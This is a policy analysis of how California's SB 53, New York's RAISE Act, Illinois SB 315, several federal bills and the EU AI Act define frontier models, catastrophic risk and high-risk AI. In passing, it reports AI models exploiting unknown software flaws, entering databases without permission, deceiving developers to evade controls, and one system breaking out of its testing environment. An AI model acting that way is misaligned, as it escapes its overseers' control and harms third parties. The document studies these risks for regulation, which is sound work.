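Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. It published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report's principle was "trust but verify", meaning that companies should disclose how they manage risks and outsiders should be able to check.

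The group told lawmakers to concentrate on *marginal* risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. It doubted that any single threshold would be enough to decide which models a law should cover. It pointed to the EU's AI Act as a more flexible design, and urged lawmakers to make sure that somebody could change the metrics as well as the threshold values.

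The group warned against generic measures of company size, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models had become highly influential. Wiener's second bill followed the group's advice on marginal risk quite closely but departed from its advice on company size.

### How SB 53 changed in 2025

SB 53 began as a modest bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the text of 27 March, which let employees report a "critical risk". The bill defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model *will result in* the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, autonomous crime or a model's escape from control. The bill applied to developers who had spent at least $100 million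 on compute for one model.

By 8 July, after the expert report, Wiener had amended SB 53 to require developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. The Assembly committee's July analysis of the bill includes the full text of that month's amendments, and its September analysis lists the later ones.

| Change | Stage | Effect on scope |
|---|---|---|
| "Critical risk" becomes "catastrophic risk", and "will result in" becomes "materially contribute to" | By 8 July | Wider |
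| More than 100 people becomes more than 50 | July committee | Wider |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards 10^26 operations | July committee | Wider |
| A developer must also have revenue above $100 million | July committee | Narrower |
| Revenue line rises to $500 million, with lighter duties below it | September | Narrower for medium-sized developers, wider for small ones |
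| Models below 10^26 operations drop out, even if a large developer makes them | September | Narrower |
| "Dangerous capability" disappears into "catastrophic risk" | September | Narrower |
| Helping a person carry out a cyberattack no longer counts | By September | Narrower |
| "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" becomes "single incident" | By September | Narrower |
| Exclusions for public information, lost share value and other cases | September | Narrower |
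| Attorney General loses the power to redefine who is covered | September | Unchanged at first, but harder to update |

The definition widened most clearly in its casualty threshold, which the July change halved. Serious injuries had counted since March, so the change did not affect which kinds of injury counted. The committee explained its other main amendments at length but gave no reason for this one.

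The rule about counting compute could matter more over time. A developer might use 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage alone passes the threshold, but their total of 1.1 × 10^26 brings the model under the law.

Most of the September amendments narrowed the bill. The committee wrote that they were meant "to address opposition concerns", but did not trace each change to a particular opponent.

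The July text defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to do any of several things, such as assist in a cyberattack, whether or not the result would be a catastrophe. Developers had to set thresholds for these capabilities and tell the Attorney General when a model first reached one. The September text required thresholds only for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and it dropped the duty to report reaching them. The ability to help with many medium-sized cyberattacks would have counted under the July text, but developers no longer have to set a threshold for it.

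The committee introduced the $100 million revenue threshold partly because the expert report had cast doubt on whether compute was enough by itself, and partly to spare start-ups. It took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published that month. The table shows what happened to a developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Annual revenue | Text of 8 July | After the July committee | Final law |
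|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Full duties | None | Lighter duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| $2 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

A developer below the revenue threshold must report serious incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. It must also publish a short report on each new model, with basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework or an assessment of catastrophic risk. At a hearing recorded by CalMatters, a news organisation, Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, described the duties for small developers as closer to what the experts had recommended.

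The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued against the bill by quoting the experts' warning about company size. They said the law should "focus on model risk, not developer size", and they too cited DeepSeek. Their point was fair for the full duties, since a company with $100 million in revenue can train a model as dangerous as a much larger company's. But they overstated it when they wrote that the bill excluded other developers. The experts also worried that a size test would catch big companies from other industries, but this does not apply to SB 53, because its size test covers only companies that train a model above the compute threshold.

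In 2024 the Chamber's coalition objected to a threshold based on a model's size, and in 2025 its members objected to one based on a company's size. Taken at face value, both objections would support a wider law that covers small, dangerous models. Anthropic supported SB 53 and praised the exemptions for smaller companies, which it thought were less likely to develop powerful models.

Under the July text, the Attorney General could have redefined "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The new definition was supposed to let developers know early whether it covered them, and to let outsiders check. The Attorney General could not have extended it to poorer developers, or to developers well behind the frontier, without new legislation. The final law instead has the California Department of Technology send recommendations to the legislature every year. This leaves the decision to elected lawmakers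 and keeps the official who prosecutes violations from also deciding who the law covers. It fits the experts' advice less well, because the thresholds stay the same unless a majority of lawmakers agrees to change them.

The Senate approved the final text on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

### Reading the final definition

SB 53's definition of "frontier model" determines which models and developers the law covers. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a frontier model as a foundation model that is trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. SB 1047 did not require models to be general-purpose, so it could have covered a very large protein model that SB 53 probably would not.

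"Catastrophic risk" decides which harms a covered developer has to think about. It has several conditions, and a risk must meet all of them.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", meaning that the developer must be able to anticipate it and that it must be more than trivial. The law sets no probability threshold, so a developer has to judge whether, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a terrible attack is material.

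Under the phrase "materially contribute", a model need not be the only cause of the harm or even the main one. If a terrorist releases a nerve agent after a model has solved a difficult step in making it, the terrorist's own responsibility does not take the risk outside the definition. The March wording, "will result in", would have given a developer more room to argue that the terrorist was the cause.

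The definition of catastrophic risk covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries count alike, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. The 50-person threshold is far below the thousands of deaths in some company frameworks. The financial threshold is twice SB 1047's $500 million and excludes non-property losses, such as a fall in a company's share price.

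**A "single incident".** The law does not define "incident".

**A listed kind of event.** The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
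- evading the control of its developer or user

The law also excludes risks from information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere. The other source cannot be a foundation model, so a developer cannot claim the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This rule applies the experts' idea of marginal risk. The Assembly committee contrasted a search engine, which can lead someone to facts about deadly pathogens, with a model that combines such facts into instructions. Only the model adds much danger. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

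Four events show how much the wording changed within three months. Each involves a frontier model and causes no serious injuries other than deaths. The question is whether the risk of each event would count as catastrophic if the developer could foresee it.

| Event | Text of 8 July | After the July committee | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nerve-gas attack kills 60 people, and a model gave expert-level help | No, the minimum is more than 100 | Yes | Yes |
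| One cyberattack kills 60 people, and a hacker directed it with a model's help | No | Yes | No, because a person was in charge |
| One group kills 60 people in 30 nerve-gas attacks, two at a time, with a model's help | No | Yes, if the attacks are one scheme | Probably not |
| An unsupervised AI agent steals $1.2 billion in 12,000 separate thefts | Yes, if the thefts are one scheme | Yes, if the thefts are one scheme | Probably not |

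The first and third events have the same number of deaths, the same weapon and the same kind of help, and differ only in how the deaths are spread. A court might treat a tightly coordinated campaign as one incident. That reading is harder because SB 1047 expressly counted "multiple related incidents" for cyberattacks on infrastructure, and the legislature removed that phrase.

A developer could defend the narrower wording by arguing that developers need to know what to test for. Almost any widely used product contributes to 60 deaths if one adds up enough separate accidents, and ordinary criminal and liability law already deals with those. That is a good reason to leave out unrelated accidents, but not to leave out a single scheme that does large harm through many small thefts or attacks. AI makes such a scheme easier to carry out because thousands of copies of one model can act at the same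 time.

The second event leaves a wider gap. A person who uses a model to attack a power grid may do as much damage as an AI agent acting alone. The March definition of "critical risk" covered a cyberattack regardless of who directed it, and the July definition of "dangerous capability" expressly included assistance. The final law lets a developer leave human-directed attacks out of its assessment of catastrophic risk, although a cautious company would probably include them anyway.

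The listed events also exclude simple errors. If a model gave a hospital the wrong doses and 60 patients died, the harm would be large enough, but the incident would not qualify because it involved no weapon, crime or escape from control.

### The law since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) reports. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). Wiener's office stated in a California Senate press release that the law creates no new liability for harm. A company whose model contributed to a catastrophe would therefore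 break SB 53 only if it had failed to publish or follow its framework or to submit required reports.

The law's figures have already reached company documents, such as OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026.

The fullest review so far is *Trust but Verify*, which Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven co-authors published for the Carnegie Endowment on 10 November 2026. They regard SB 53 as a "critical first step" whose main value is the evidence it will produce. They say that deciding which companies such rules should cover is among the choices that will shape California's approach for years. They also want the state to strengthen outside evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. Some contributors have ties to organizations the law affects. Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 expert group, has since joined Anthropic, and another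 co-author now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

The Carnegie paper's concern about incidents is well founded, partly because of the September amendments. The paper reports that in the year after the law passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Under the July text, a developer would have had to report any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control that damaged property. Under the final law, either counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or physical injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into a company's database and injured nobody might therefore never appear in a mandatory report.

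Outsiders have little official data for judging the law. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records act. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must publish anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, but only from 1 January 2027.

The Department of Technology's first recommendations on scope are due by the same date. After consulting academics, companies, open-source developers and other governments, the department may suggest replacing compute or revenue with another measure, such as a test of capabilities. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate, estimated that this work could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The review covers the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" but not "catastrophic risk",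 so no official has a duty to reconsider its 50-person minimum, its rule about unsupervised cyberattacks or the words "single incident".

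## How California's wording spread to New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 replaced its main definitions with California's. Illinois has since enacted a related law, and the most detailed federal bill of 2026 also builds on California's wording.

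### New York's first version

The text that lawmakers passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, resembled the vetoed SB 1047 more than SB 53. It defined a "frontier model" in two ways:

- a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a compute cost above $100 million
- a model that a developer made from such a model by "knowledge distillation", at a compute cost above $5 million

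In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, giving it similar abilities for much less compute. If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, as in the SB 1047 example, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the general threshold. The clause therefore covered models that a compute threshold alone would miss, but it did not cover a model distilled from an already distilled model.

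The RAISE Act placed its duties only on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. In practice, the clause therefore applied to big developers, including those that sell small, cheap versions of their best models. The law firm Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) called the clause a "trap" for start-ups, giving the example of a company with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to write safety protocols for mass-casualty events. That company's model might have counted as frontier, but the company would have had no duties until it had spent more than three times its capital on training compute.

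"Critical harm" required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. When another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, it could have foreseen that person's conduct, and it could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

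The act barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban also applied to models the company never released.

### What Hochul's amendments changed

Hochul wrote in a memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), she made her signature conditional on lawmakers agreeing to changes. Her complaint applies more to the bill's duties than to its definition of a frontier model, because the June text gave exact figures for compute and cost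 but did not specify when a risk was "unreasonable" or which safeguards were "appropriate".

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the cost floor and the distillation clause. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill adopts California's rule on which models count, which is limited to foundation models. It also adopts California's $500 million revenue threshold for the fullest duties.

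The change brought some models and companies under the law and took others out. In the examples below, each developer has trained no other frontier model unless the table lists one.

| Developer and model | June 2025 text | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory with $100 million in revenue spends $200 million on compute for a general model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations | Full duties | Lighter duties |
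| Computing prices fall, and a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a general model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $75 million | None | Full duties |
| A company with $2 billion in revenue distils its covered model into a small one, using 10^25 operations that cost $10 million | Small model covered | Small model not covered |
| A company with $2 billion in revenue spends $200 million on a protein model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations | Full duties | Probably none |

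Removing the cost floor was an improvement, because as prices fell it would have excluded more large models from the law every year. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* had described the original wording as deliberately narrow because it required both a very large investment and a very large model.

Losing the distillation clause matters most when a company distils a rival's model. A company that distils its own model has already had to assess the larger one, and the smaller one is unlikely to be more dangerous, but a company that distils a rival's may have made no such assessment. The amended law probably does not add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total, because it counts only later training that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", and a distilled model is usually a separate model.

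New York also replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", using California's definition almost word for word. The table below assumes that the developer could have foreseen and prevented each event.

| Event | "Critical harm", June 2025 | "Catastrophic risk", as amended |
|---|---|---|
| One nerve-gas attack kills 60 people, with expert-level help from a model | No, the minimum is 100 | Yes |
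| One group kills 120 people in 60 nerve-gas attacks, with the same help | Yes | Probably not, because there is no single incident |
| An unsupervised AI agent steals $1.2 billion in 12,000 thefts | Yes | Probably not, for the same reason |
| An unsupervised agent running a dam recklessly floods a town, causing $2 billion in damage but no injuries | Yes | No, unless it evaded human control |

The dam example has a different result under New York's June text because that text covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, while California's list includes only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft. Neither New York text covers a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help.

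The amendments narrowed incident reporting too. Under the June text, a developer had to report a theft of model weights if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The amended law adopts California's condition that a theft must be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury.

The most significant provision removed was the ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk. The maximum fine also fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. MultiState notes that the final law lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, but lawmakers had already dropped both by June 2025, so their removal was not part of the deal with Hochul.

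New York still goes further than California in some respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will charge large developers for the cost of supervision and can require more information from developers. It will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so outsiders can see which companies accept that the law covers them. The office has no express power to change the compute or revenue thresholds, but from 2028 it must report to the legislature every year and can recommend changes to the law.

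### Illinois and the first federal drafts

Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, in 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, although the laws differ on which companies and models must have one.

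On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they acted partly because of a need for more uniform rules. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office lists "frontier model", "large frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk" among the defined terms. A news report carried by ArcaMax puts the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million, the same as in California.

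The draft would also have pre-empted, or overridden, state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The bar could have suspended the frontier laws of all three states.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of their draft into H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, which they introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill keeps California's threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers into three tiers, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it.

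| Tier | Condition | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | Reports on new models and on safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework and yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier |

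The bill measures spending over the previous 36 months, including money for development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A laboratory with $300 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would need a published framework under the bill, but has only the lighter duties in California. The bill does not fully close California's gap for rich laboratories that earn little, although *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* credits it with doing so. A laboratory that raised billions but had no product to sell would still fall below the $50 million line. According to the same post, the top tier would probably contain about five companies.

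Spending on AI is a better measure than total revenue for selecting frontier developers, and it addresses the California expert group's warning about generic measures of company size. But the federal bill's spending test can exclude companies that California includes. A company with $2 billion in revenue that had spent $400 million on AI, including one model trained with more than 10^26 operations, would have full duties in California but only the lowest tier under the federal bill.

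A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out, could not lower them. As better training methods make dangerous capabilities possible with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to those smaller models. One argument for this limit is that it assures small companies that a regulator cannot extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. But it also stops the regulator from covering dangerous models the law misses, and in a law against catastrophes, missing them is a more dangerous error than covering too many.

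The federal bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses California's figures of about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and still requires a single incident. It adds a model's help with a "cyber weapon" to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covered by California's SB 53. A developer would therefore have to consider the risk of a hacker using its model to build software that shuts down a power grid, which SB 53 allows it to leave out.

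The bill's incident-reporting rule is also broader than California's. The sponsors' summary lists theft of model weights and loss of control as reportable incidents, without California's requirement that someone be killed or injured. When the bill came out, co-sponsor Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached other systems. California's rule would not require such an escape to be reported as a loss of control unless someone was killed or injured.

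In exchange for these improvements, the July bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targeted. Capitol Releases carried statements from supporters who welcomed the bill as a step forward. The bill's pre-emption was narrower than the June draft's, and state laws on how businesses use AI, the protection of minors and the government's own purchases would have survived.

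### When the definition limits the government

The FRONTIER Act would also give the definition of catastrophic risk a new function by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if a company uses the model only internally. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The federal government could not use any other power to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

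Politico published a draft bill from Anthropic on 16 October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the story. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Politico noted that this language mirrored California's.

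SB 53 uses a threshold of 50 people to define which risks a developer must assess, though a cautious company can assess smaller ones too. Anthropic's draft used the same threshold to limit when the government could act, so officials could not have used this power to block a model even if they were certain it was about to help someone kill 40 people. The draft's list of causes, as Politico reported it, also omits chemical weapons, so a nerve-gas attack would not have qualified however many people it killed.

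Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic said the draft set out "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft.

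### The bills of late 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Three newer proposals give the government stronger powers or leave more room for the states. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced their plan for the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (press release, carried by Targeted News Service). The table draws on the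 sponsors' summary of the July bill and on the comparison of the newer three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Government's power over a model | Who evaluates models or developers | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Temporary orders against imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed private verifiers | Barred in the areas the bill covers |
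| FRONTIER Act, revised | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Independent verifiers | Survive |
| MONITOR Act | Must approve an advanced model before release | Independent verifiers | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Sets binding standards and can block release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Survive |

The MONITOR Act would in effect write into law the Trump administration's current practice of reviewing models before release. A scope error would have more serious consequences under such a law than under SB 53. If a disclosure law like SB 53 wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork, but under a licensing law the developer could not release the model without permission.

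The SAFE draft extends regulation furthest beyond the finished model. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, impose limits on how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or on the inputs they use to develop frontier models. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. That could cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's database without injuring anyone, a case California's incident rule may miss. Most of the draft's measures would start after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

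### One definition or several

Supporters of a shared definition mainly cite cost and clarity. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the July bill, wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the view that consistent national standards support innovation better than fragmented ones. Companies also have an interest in a shared definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews an OpenAI plan that would write the three state laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states.

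The argument for uniform wording is strong for the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. If every state counted compute differently, a company would have to repeat the calculation for each state, and a company near a threshold could be covered in New York but not in California. The argument is weaker for definitions of harm, because a company that faces two lists of catastrophes can assess its models against the longer list and satisfy both laws with one document.

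States can also reduce duplication without using identical wording. New York's amended law lets its new office designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that follows the designated rule also complies with New York's, as long as it sends the state a copy of each report.

Legislatures that copy a definition also copy its mistakes. New York adopted California's "single incident" wording and its rule that stolen weights must be reported only if the theft leads to injury, although New York's own June text had handled both better. It also dropped a rule on distilled models that has no equivalent in California. The FRONTIER Act kept California's basic structure but added cyber weapons, which shows that lawmakers can borrow a definition and still repair it. They are less likely to do so if their goal is to match another state's text.

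Pre-emption makes mistakes harder to correct, because a state that notices one can no longer fix it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought that, as written, its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The newer bills come closer to that position. A federal minimum would give companies one set of basic terms, though not the single rulebook that Peters wanted.

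Even without pre-emption, laws that share wording can diverge. New York copied California's wording into its own statute instead of referring to California's law, so if California changes its compute or revenue test, New York will keep the old one until its own legislature acts. California's first official recommendations on who and what its law should cover are due on 1 January 2027, the day New York's amended act takes effect. In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues expect California's choices to affect other governments.

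## "High-risk": the label for AI in everyday decisions

The frontier laws of California and New York do not apply to a small program that ranks job applicants, because training it takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. Other laws cover such programs by regulating particular uses of AI, whatever the size of the model. The EU's AI Act calls the uses it regulates most heavily "high-risk". Colorado adopted the same label in 2024 and abandoned it two years later, before its law had taken effect.

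### Two routes into the EU category

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk in two cases. The first covers products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a "safety component" of one, and if an outside body must assess the product. Software that stops a lift when it detects a fault would probably qualify.

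The other case covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. It includes programs that screen job applicants or score people's credit, and various police tools.

The Commission's 2021 proposal treated every system meant for a listed use as high-risk. The Council and Parliament each wanted an exemption, as described in a note in Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023). The Council would have excluded a system whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision. Parliament would have covered a system only if it posed a "significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. A developer that thought its system posed no such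 risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would then have had three months to respond.

The final text, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, has elements of both. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
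- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review
- it does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed areas

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. In EU data protection law, profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will do a job. A program that ranks CVs therefore stays high-risk, while one that only converts CVs into a standard format could be exempt.

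### The objection to self-assessment

In a statement in September 2023, during the trilogue, 118 civil society organisations asked lawmakers to restore the Commission's wording. They objected that companies would decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. They predicted that countries would interpret the category differently, that authorities would lack the staff to check companies' claims, and that unscrupulous developers would gain an advantage over responsible ones. *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), a page about the statement by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the exemption "the result of corporate lobbying", but the statement gives no evidence for this.

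Under the Commission's wording, developers would also have had to classify their own systems. But it is much easier to tell whether a program evaluates job applicants than whether its risk is significant, and a developer that wants to avoid the duties can exploit the difficulty of judging risk. The four conditions and the ban on profiling reduce this problem because they give an authority definite criteria to check.

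The final Act has no three-month review. The provider must write down its assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and hand over the assessment if an authority asks. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish registration for exempt systems. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Parliament and the Council kept a simplified form of registration after the EU's data protection bodies objected. Without the register, an authority might not know which companies had exempted systems, and so whose assessments to request.

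The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe the high-risk category as "limited and proportionate". The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the drafts also interpret the exemption from this category narrowly. They treat an AI agent made of several parts as one system, so a provider cannot exempt it by showing that each part performs only a minor task. Freshfields, also a law firm, notes an exception for components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

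Under the drafts, a general clause in the terms of use forbidding high-risk uses also does not take a system out of scope if the provider's marketing or technical examples make such a use feasible and foreseeable. Under France's 2022 draft, such a clause might have been enough.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which made compliance more expensive than expected. The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were finished, but lawmakers chose fixed dates.

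| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 | Delay of 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 | Delay of 12 months |
| "Safety component" | "Safety function" undefined | Defined by purpose, with exclusions | Narrower scope |
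| Machinery | AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly | Commission must add matching rules to machinery law by August 2028 | Moved to another law |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Wider scope |
| General-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025 | Same | None |

The Omnibus did not change the Annex III list or the conditions for exemption. A CV-ranking program is still high-risk, but its provider has sixteen more months before the duties begin.

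For some systems, however, the delay amounts to an exemption. When a high-risk system is already on the market before the duties begin, they apply only if its design later changes significantly. Under the original timetable, a CV-ranking program first sold in March 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk rules from its first sale. Now it won't have to meet them, even after December 2027, unless its provider significantly redesigns it. Selling a single copy before the deadline also protects later copies of the same type and model. Many AI products change often enough to lose this protection quickly, but the rule gives providers a reason to describe changes as minor. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

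The new reading of "safety component" does change scope. A component now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control do not count if that use is unrelated to safety. DLA Piper contrasts factory AI that saves energy, and may only waste power if it fails, with AI that detects dangerous overheating and shuts equipment down.

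The narrowing is modest because a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. Unlike the main definition, that rule does not mention property, so an optimisation program whose failure could ruin equipment without hurting anyone may no longer count as a safety component. According to Paul, Weiss, however, the Commission's draft guidelines still count danger to property.

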